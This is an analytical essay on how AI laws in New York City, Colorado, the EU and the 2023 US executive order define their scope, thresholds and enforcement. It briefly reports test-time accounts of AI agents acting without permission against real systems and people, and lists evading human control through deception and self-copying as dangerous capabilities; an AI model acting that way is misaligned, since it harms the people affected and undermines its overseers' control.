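*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, explains that the law applies to screening at any stage, so an employer can't avoid it by having a person make the final choice among candidates whom software has shortlisted. But the law does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés and invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates. It is less clear whether the law covers a chatbot that writes a paragraph about each applicant. A closing line such as "recommend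 for interview" is a recommendation, but a plain summary arguably isn't a simplified output, even though it may influence a recruiter just as much.

The definition may have contributed to a modest delay. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the department did not begin enforcing it until 5 July, after revising its rules in response to comments from employers, software makers and advocacy groups. A second draft in December 2022 changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus", and the final version widened the range of techniques again. But in each round the definition was one of seven listed changes. The others covered matters such as who could be an auditor and what data an audit should use, so the department would have needed time for a second draft anyway.

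### What researchers and auditors found

The definition had a clearer effect once the law was in force. In a study by Wright and colleagues (2024), *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the public pages of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job seeker might. They searched between 24 October and 9 November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 with published audits and 13 with notices to candidates.

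| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. An outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers who comply but not those who violate the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. One employer in the study published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, its tool was not covered.

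The sample leaned towards large firms and professional jobs, because the researchers drew it mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices sent to applicants. The 23 denials are at most weak evidence because so few employers replied, and some of those that denied using such software may really have used none.

Employers also had a reason to avoid the law regardless of its wording, since a published audit with a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Fear of lawsuits was therefore probably much of the reason employers avoided the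 law, and the definition made it easy for them to do so.

Even an employer that accepts the law may publish an audit that reveals little. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing between impact ratios for a whole applicant pool and for a particular position. In the city's example, an auditor merges data from several employers, which can hide a low ratio at one of them.

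In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and described the enforcement as "ineffective". The auditors interviewed staff, examined procedures and called the city's 311 information line posing as complainants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

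The definition can't explain that second result, because all 32 companies had published bias audits. Weak enforcement reduced the law's effect even on employers that had placed themselves within its scope. For other employers, the effects of the definition and of weak enforcement are hard to separate. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department had that power but rarely used it, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violators nobody had complained about.

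The department did agree to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools. An inspector would need these to see how much weight an employer actually gives a score. But the department still hasn't promised to ask for them when nobody has complained about the employer.

### Colorado's first definition

Colorado's legislature went much further than New York's council. Its AI Act, SB 24-205, would have covered most important decisions that businesses make about people. Legislators introduced the bill in April 2024 and passed it within a month, and Governor Jared Polis signed it in May. Three linked terms set its scope:

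- A "high-risk" AI system was one that made a consequential decision, or was a substantial factor in making one.
- A "consequential decision" was one with a legal or similarly significant effect on whether someone got a job, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or on what terms.
- A "substantial factor" was an AI output that assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering its outcome.

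This test was broader than New York's. If an employer gave a software score 40% of the total and an interview another 40%, Local Law 144 would not have applied, but SB 24-205 would have, because the score could alter the outcome. However, the act based its definition of an AI system on the OECD's, which requires that the system "infers" how to produce its outputs. A fixed points formula written by a person would therefore have raised the same question in Colorado as in the EU.

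Businesses that used a high-risk system would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", carry out impact assessments and let people appeal against adverse decisions. Developers would have had separate duties.

### Postponement, lawsuit and replacement

None of this took effect. The act was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June, as Lowenstein Sandler records. It did so in a special session in August 2025, after earlier attempts to amend the act had failed.

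In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general to stop enforcement of the act. It objected in particular to the duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", a term it called unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI regulation, according to *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026). The department argued instead that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Three days later a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

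xAI's complaint was partly about a definition, but not about the scope definition. The company was disputing what harm it had to prevent, which would have been just as unclear if the act had covered only a handful of systems. Nor is the case an example of a court striking down an AI law for vagueness, because a temporary order does not decide whether the term was too vague.

On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which covers "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) that "materially influences" a consequential decision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes.

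A landlord might buy a screening score for each applicant from a software company. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the company has fitted it to the rent records of past tenants. In the table, "materially influences" has its ordinary meaning.

| How the landlord uses the score | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejects everyone who scores below 50 | In | In |
| A manager weighs the score against income and references, and it often tips the balance | In | In |
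| A manager checks the score but nearly always follows the references | In, because the score could alter the outcome | Doubtful, because it rarely does |

The change in wording matters only in the last row. The test is now what a score does rather than what it could do, which is harder for an applicant to find out. This may also create some of the same difficulty as in New York, since the landlord knows how the manager treats the score and the applicant doesn't.

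The change in duties affects the landlord in every row. Under the 2024 act, a landlord who used a score that disproportionately excluded Black applicants would have had to show reasonable care to prevent that. Under the new law, the landlord has to meet the transparency requirements and respect applicants' rights, while older laws against housing discrimination continue to apply. The new duties apply to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay them.

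### Why Colorado's start date slipped

Colorado delayed its law's effective date by eleven months, from February 2026 to January 2027. In June 2024, a month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, published a letter promising revisions, including a narrower definition of AI that would cover only the riskiest systems. They also wanted to shift duties from small businesses that use AI to the developers, and to rely more on enforcement after the fact than on disclosure in advance. Polis and other state officials were worried about innovation and competition, CFO Dive reports. A narrower definition would have eased those worries by reducing the number of companies with duties, so the dispute over the law's scope was partly about its cost to businesses.

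Industry objected more directly to the cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* traces the new law to several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and others that feared significant costs for companies with customers or employees in the state. Many in the technology industry predicted that companies would avoid Colorado altogether. Liability was also unsettled. Under the replacement, a company can't use a contract to make someone else pay for its own discriminatory use of an automated tool. Holland & Knight (2026) singles out this provision as requiring immediate review of contracts with AI suppliers.

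The legislature's 2026 changes are the best evidence that the dispute was mainly about the law's duties rather than its definition. If the definition had been the main obstacle, legislators could have rewritten the three terms and kept the duties. They did rewrite the terms, but Morrison Foerster (2026) judged that the law still has "broad applicability" across consequential decisions. Legislators also removed the duty that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked and that businesses had expected to be expensive.

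Federal pressure may have influenced the timing of the replacement, but it doesn't explain the first postponement, which the legislature passed eight months before xAI sued. The governor signed SB 26-189 twenty days after the Justice Department moved to intervene in xAI's lawsuit, while proposals to override state AI laws were also circulating in Congress. Negotiations over a rewrite had been going on for years, so the lawsuit more likely hastened an agreement and weakened the side that wanted to keep the discrimination duty.

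The definition of a high-risk system therefore contributed to the delay, mostly because it was one way to decide how many businesses would bear the law's costs. The delay also hurt tenants, because landlords were already using statistical scores. An applicant rejected because of a score in March 2026 would have had a right of appeal under the original timetable, but because of the delay, Colorado's AI law gave that applicant no rights.

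## General-purpose models and systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems by intended purpose, the use that a provider specifies in its instructions and marketing. A large language model has no intended purpose in this sense, because it can translate a menu, screen a CV or explain how a virus spreads. Its developer may never learn how a customer uses it. Under the proposal, a company that turned such a model into a hiring tool would have had to meet all the high-risk duties, while the model's developer would have had almost none.

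That left a gap because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, a model acquires its capabilities in training and every system built on it inherits them. If a model can help someone break into a computer network, it can do so whether a bank or a school is using it. An inspector who examined only the bank's customer-service chatbot would probably miss this capability.

### How models got into the Act

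Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added the first clause on "general purpose AI systems" in November 2021. It covered systems with widely useful functions such as translation, image recognition and question answering. Selling such a system still did not by itself bring it under the Act. Whoever gave it a purpose the Act regulated took on the provider's duties.

A year later the Council reversed its position. Its text of 25 November 2022 applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use. The Commission was to set the details in a later act, up to 18 months after the law took effect, and a developer could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the date of the Council's text. The clause was a poor fit for ChatGPT because people might use a chatbot for nearly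 everything on the high-risk list. OpenAI would have had to manage the risks of every such use in advance or rule them all out.

*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) dates the decision to cover the underlying models to ChatGPT's launch. That date is right for the models, but the Council had already been arguing about general-purpose systems for a year.

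The European Parliament moved the duties from the system to the model in its June 2023 position. It used the term "foundation model", which Stanford researchers had coined in 2021, for a model trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts, document the model and register it. Parliament set no size threshold, so a small company would have had much the same duties for its language model as OpenAI had for GPT-4.

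### Four weeks in late 2023

By late October the negotiators were moving towards a tiered scheme, with heavier duties for the most capable models. On 10 November representatives of France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models, and a technical meeting broke up early. The three governments then circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no sanctions at first.

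The three governments argued that risk comes from how people use a model, so the law should regulate uses. They also wanted to protect Europe's few developers, notably Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were trying to catch up with much richer American companies. Parliament's negotiators replied that a small business building on someone else's model can't see how the developer trained it or fix its faults, yet would be liable for them.

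The governments had a reasonable case for a biased hiring tool, because much depends on how the employer sets it up. Their case is weaker for dangers that come from a model's general abilities. Rules for hospitals and banks don't cover an amateur who uses a model to write malicious software, because the amateur is not a regulated business.

The deal of 8 December was a compromise between the two sides. Every developer of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The deal kept the codes of conduct as a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance.

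Negotiators set the threshold for the stricter tier at 10^25 training operations. At the time, this probably covered GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, and no European developer had announced a model that large. France and Germany could therefore accept binding duties, since the heavier ones fell, for the moment, on American companies. The dispute was over whether model developers should have binding duties at all, and a narrow definition of scope helped to end it.

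### How the Act classifies a model

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems (European Commission, *Article 3*). It sets no numerical threshold and doesn't list the tasks. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

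Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities shown by the most advanced general-purpose models. This test is relative, so a model that was among the best in 2024 may be far behind in 2026 without having changed. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or its possible harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.

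A developer can't easily tell whether its model matches the best in the world, particularly before training is finished. *Article 51* of the Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its total training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. *Recital 111* counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards that total, along with the main training run. It describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and calls the threshold "initial".

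The procedure then has several steps, most of them in the European Commission's *Article 52*:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the line.
2. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.
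3. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. If it accepts, the extra duties end on the day it informs the developer.
4. The Commission may also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation.

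Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the training compute (or the money, time or energy used) (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). Other criteria are the kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and numbers of users (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

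The last criterion fits awkwardly with the rest because it measures popularity, and a cheap, mediocre model could easily meet it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so if the Commission designated a model because it was popular, the developer could fairly argue that the model doesn't belong in the category.

If a developer found a better training method and matched the world's best models with 8 × 10^24 operations, its model would have high-impact capabilities under Article 3(64), and the extra duties would apply. But the model would fall below the compute threshold, and until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, its guidelines require developers to notify it only when they meet that threshold or make certain large modifications. The Commission would have to discover the model itself. Even for models above the threshold, it relies on the compute figures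 developers report, because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes, no regulator has an independent technical means of checking them.

### A number for "general-purpose"

The threshold of 10^25 operations applies to the upper tier. For the lower tier, developers had only the definition in Article 3(63) to guide them until 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties began. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that day, set an indicative test instead of listing the tasks that a general-purpose model must perform. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

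The figure comes from a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. By the usual approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 floating-point operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A model with a hundred times as many parameters would reach 10^25 on the same amount of data.

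A model's capabilities can override the compute threshold in either direction. A model trained only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even at 10^24 operations, because it does one job, while a smaller model that can do many different things is general-purpose. Most of the Commission's examples are easy to accept, but the one about music is odd. It excludes a model that composes songs from written prompts because its range of tasks is narrow, yet the Commission's test includes models that draw pictures from written prompts. The recital the Commission relies on mentions both audio and images as flexible forms of content.

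The training-compute test is far easier to apply than the guidelines on "AI systems", which leave the status of logistic regression in doubt. A company can quickly calculate how much compute it used for training. The Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, however, and the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy that it may replace.

The threshold also rose considerably in a few months. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* puts the draft threshold for companies that modify a model at a third of the original training threshold, or about 3 × 10^21 operations. This implies a draft training threshold of around 10^22, a tenth of the final one. The Commission explains that several models it had used as reference points came from universities and non-profit groups, which it didn't think the Act should cover. Even so, at least 201 models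 exceeded the higher threshold and another 126 may have, according to an Epoch AI count reported in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The Act may also cover some models that the public can't use. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that models they keep in-house are out of scope. A developer could still rely on the research exclusion if it used an unreleased model only for experiments, but probably not if it also used the model to run a commercial service in Europe.

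### When a company modifies someone else's model

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have built, and the Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a software company in Lyon downloads an open model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. The original training took 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. A third of the original training compute is 10^25 operations. The company might train the model further on one of three data sets.

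| Further training | Operations | Share of original | Is the company a provider of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion tokens of contracts | 3.6 × 10^21 | 0.012% | No |
| 3 trillion tokens of legal and business text | 3.6 × 10^24 | 12% | No |
| 10 trillion tokens of general text | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes, of a model with systemic risk |

Because the modification doesn't change the number of parameters, the rule in effect compares amounts of training data. The company becomes a provider once it trains on more than about 8.3 trillion tokens, a third of the number the original developer used. It would then have to notify the Commission and assess the modified model's risks. Its ordinary documentation would cover only the changes it had made.

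The result in the second row would change if the developer had kept its figures secret and the company had no way to estimate them. The guidelines would then use a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Since 3.6 × 10^24 is above that, the company would count as a provider rather than a customer.

Almost every real case resembles the first row. The company that trained on contracts would have been a provider under the draft guidelines, since its 3.6 × 10^21 operations exceed the draft threshold. Under the final guidelines, it would need nearly 2,800 times as many operations to become one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission expects more modifiers to become providers in future as companies spend more on modification.

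The one-third rule protects small businesses from duties they could hardly meet, but it's a poor guide to danger. A short round of fine-tuning, using a tiny fraction of the original compute, can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The guidelines justify the threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't foresee how such large modifications will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The developer of an open model can consider in advance what fine-tuning might do, but it can't stop others from fine-tuning the model.

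Companies also change a model's behaviour without training it, by adding instructions, filters or a search tool. These changes use no training compute for the one-third rule to measure. Sun and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether a modification belongs to the model or to the system around it.

### The late code and the first enforcement

The Act required the code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, but it appeared on 10 July, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* (2025). The duties it explains still began on 2 August, 23 days later. For high-risk systems, by contrast, missing standards helped to justify a sixteen-month postponement.

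The scope definition probably did not cause the code's delay. The code covers what developers must do, and the Commission addressed which models the rules cover in separate guidelines, published eight days after the code. The delay did little harm, because the Commission had no power to fine these developers for another year. Most of the leading Western companies signed the code, with Meta the notable exception.

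That year was planned. The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for the rules, spent it holding what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues". Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

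The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, so the office must have at least a working list of those models. Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that such a list is published, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of how many models developers have notified, how many classifications they have contested, or whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge whether the right to rebut a classification helps developers avoid the additional duties in practice.

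### What the dispute cost and what it gained

The open fight over foundation models lasted four weeks. Other stages took far longer.

| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| Proposal to political agreement, April 2021 to December 2023 | Nearly 32 months |
| The open dispute over foundation models, within that period | 4 weeks |
| Agreement to entry into force, August 2024 | Nearly 8 months |
| Entry into force to the first duties for models, August 2025 | 12 months |
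| First duties to enforcement powers, August 2026 | 12 months |

The dispute delayed the Act by four weeks at most, because the negotiators held their final session on 6 December, as already scheduled, and still had to settle police use of facial recognition. A four-week delay would mean that the AI Office gained its powers in early August 2026 instead of early July.

Schwab and colleagues record that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests, and that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. Developers of the most capable models already had duties in the EU to assess and reduce such risks, but the AI Office couldn't yet penalise them. The one-year wait for enforcement powers explains this much better than the 2023 dispute does.

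However, the argument over scope also led to binding rules for the most capable models. If the EU had passed the Commission's proposal quickly, in 2022, the Act would have had no duties designed for these models. If France, Germany and Italy had prevailed, developers would have had codes of conduct without sanctions. The EU would then have had no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, like the other jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' survey. Avoiding that was worth a few weeks, provided that the AI Office uses its powers.

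Enforcing the Act against the leading developers of general-purpose models may be difficult. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues cite, considers such enforcement politically fragile. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara fears that the US administration will treat it as an attack on American commercial interests, according to Bertuzzi's report on the start of enforcement. These obstacles would exist under any definition of a general-purpose model.

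The dispute reduced what the law covers. Parliament would have required every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce its risks, but the December deal limited that duty to the top tier. The developer of a model trained with just under 10^25 operations only has to produce documentation and respect copyright, unless the model matches the most capable models or the Commission designates it. These lighter duties are probably sensible for a small model with modest abilities.

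### A threshold from 2023

The number of models in the top tier has grown since the deal. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations in the following months, compared with perhaps two when negotiators chose that threshold. According to Ansari, the training compute of leading models doubles about every six months. If that has held since December 2023, compute has doubled six times, and a threshold in the same position relative to the leading models would now be 64 times as high, at 6.4 × 10^26.

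Legislators foresaw that the thresholds would need updating. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend them by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads this as a statutory duty, though the words "when necessary" leave the Commission considerable discretion. The Act sets no automatic formula or deadline for updates. Parliament and the Council also have three months to object to any change, and they can extend that period by another three.

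The Commission's research centre convened outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and one of their six reports covered compute thresholds, according to the European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025). Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note of February 2026 made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi reports that by April national governments had also asked for an update, and the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began, and there appears to have been no formal proposal to change it by early December.

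The immediate effect of leaving the threshold unchanged is more oversight, because the law covers more models. Developers well behind the leaders now have to notify the Commission and either accept the heavier duties or prove that their models lack high-impact capabilities. In each contested case, the AI Office, which has a small staff, must weigh evidence, hear the developer and give reasons. The delay in updating the threshold could therefore divert attention from the few models the top tier was meant for.

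Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would also have a drawback. Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, so the Commission would have to identify the dangerous ones individually. The compute estimates that Schwab and colleagues use put Mistral below 10^26. A higher threshold would therefore free the French company from the presumption, much as France wanted in 2023, while keeping it for the largest American models.

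## The 2023 US executive order and its compute threshold

On 30 October 2023, 39 days before EU negotiators agreed on a compute threshold for AI models, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a US threshold of 10^26 operations. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can only use powers the president already has, and the next president can cancel it by signing another order.

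### Two definitions

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order as published in the Federal Register, takes its definition of AI from the U.S. Code. Under that definition, AI is any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people. The order defines an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that uses AI even in part. Like the OECD's 2019 definition, the order's definition of AI does not list "content" as an output, but the order defines generative AI separately.

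Companies had little reason to fight over this definition, because it mostly set the topics of guidelines, reports and pilot projects that federal agencies had to produce. Otherwise, it could have started the same argument about spreadsheets as in New York and Brussels.

For the reporting duties on developers, the order introduced a new term, "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" usually describes goods with both civilian and military uses. A model has to meet all five parts of the definition:

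| Element | Can a developer check it before training? |
|---|---|
| Training on broad data | Yes, though the order does not define "broad" |
| General use of self-supervision | Yes |
| At least tens of billions of parameters | Yes |
| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | Roughly |
| High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety, either already or after easy modification | No |

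Self-supervision means that a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, such as the next word, without people labelling examples. Because of the word "generally", a developer couldn't escape the definition by adding some labelled data. The requirement on parameters is stricter and excludes a model with eight billion parameters however dangerous it is. The definition would therefore cover too few models if developers managed to fit dangerous abilities into smaller ones.

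The fifth element makes the definition one of dangerous capability. The order gives three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

A model meets the order's definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop people from using its dangerous abilities. This is sensible because fine-tuning can remove such safeguards. But it also makes those abilities hard to measure, because a tester has to estimate what a determined attacker could get a modified model to do. The order sets no test for this and doesn't specify how much easier it must become to develop or use a weapon before the change is "substantial".

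### Numbers in place of a test

Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its flaws. Testing under these guidelines could not alone have determined which models companies had to report, because the order also covered training that was still being planned, and a model cannot be tested before it exists. A company can, however, estimate a model's training compute in advance.

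The order therefore required the Commerce Department to define "technical conditions" for reporting and to update them regularly, which is a delegated update. It set no deadline for the first version. Until Commerce acted, three interim thresholds applied:

- 10^26 operations for training any model;
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA;
- 10^20 operations a second for a computing cluster in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second.

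The order gives no reason for these figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 20 billion parameters, which meets the definition's size requirement, would need more than 800 trillion tokens.

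The threshold for clusters fits the one for models. A cluster at the line would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or just under 12 days, to train a model at the threshold if it ran at its theoretical maximum. At 40% of the maximum it would take 29 days. The government would therefore learn who was able to train such a model in about a month, whatever those companies disclosed about their plans.

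The biological threshold doesn't fit the definition. A model trained on protein sequences has narrow training data and few uses, and it may have far fewer than ten billion parameters. The interim clause covered it anyway, because it applied to "any model" above the threshold. The compute thresholds stood in for the definition but could classify a model differently. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have exceeded the general threshold, while a chatbot trained with 5 × 10^25 would have fallen below it even if it could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Since the clause imposed a duty to report, including the weather model would do little harm, and missing the chatbot would be the more serious error.

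### What companies had to report

Developers of potential dual-use foundation models had to tell the government about:

- any current or planned training, and how they were protecting it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they were protecting those;
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to make the model safer.

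Until NIST issued its testing guidelines, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on their models' ability to help develop biological weapons, find software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy themselves. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power. These requirements did not give the government the power to stop a training run or a release.

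The legal power came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the military, including by demanding information for studies of the country's industrial base. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would build on these models, so the government needed to know who was developing them and whether they were reliable and secure. Commerce added that the government needed to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. This is a plausible basis for collecting information, but the power to collect it would hardly support a ban on releasing a dangerous model.

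Biden invoked a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for cloud computing. He directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The interim test for such models again used 10^26 operations, but combined it with the cluster conditions.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duties on developers and owners of computing clusters. The department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. By comparison, the EU AI Act's first duties on models took effect more than four years after the Act was proposed.

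### The proposed reporting rule

The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", but the survey appears to have been conducted only once. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, published its proposal for regular reports on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
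|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters | 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with connections above 100 gigabits a second | 10^20 operations a second, with connections above 300 gigabits a second |
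| Reports | Ongoing | Quarterly, including plans for the next six months |

A company planning a large training run would email BIS, which would send it questions to answer within 30 days. The company would then have to report every quarter until it had nothing to declare for seven quarters in a row. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, that would be about 330 hours each, a small burden for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations.

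The proposal repeated the definition of a dual-use foundation model almost word for word, but the duty to notify BIS depended only on the compute thresholds. The definition would have mattered afterwards, when BIS asked about a company's dual-use models. The developer of the weather model would have had to notify BIS by email but could then have explained that its model was harmless.

BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so a company that counted the pair as one would report half the true figure. But its proposal made the count less clear by referring to a "training run", where the order had referred to the computing power used to train a model. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the main training and 3 × 10^25 for later refinement, the total would exceed the threshold, but the developer could argue that these were two separate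 runs, each below it.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. The case of the dangerous chatbot supports that objection. However, BIS could not have used the capability definition alone to obtain advance notice of training. It had asked for comments on the thresholds, the reporting schedule and the storage of companies' data.

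The rule's comment period ended on 11 October 2024, just over three months before a new president took office. That November, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule appears to have been neither finalized nor formally withdrawn since.

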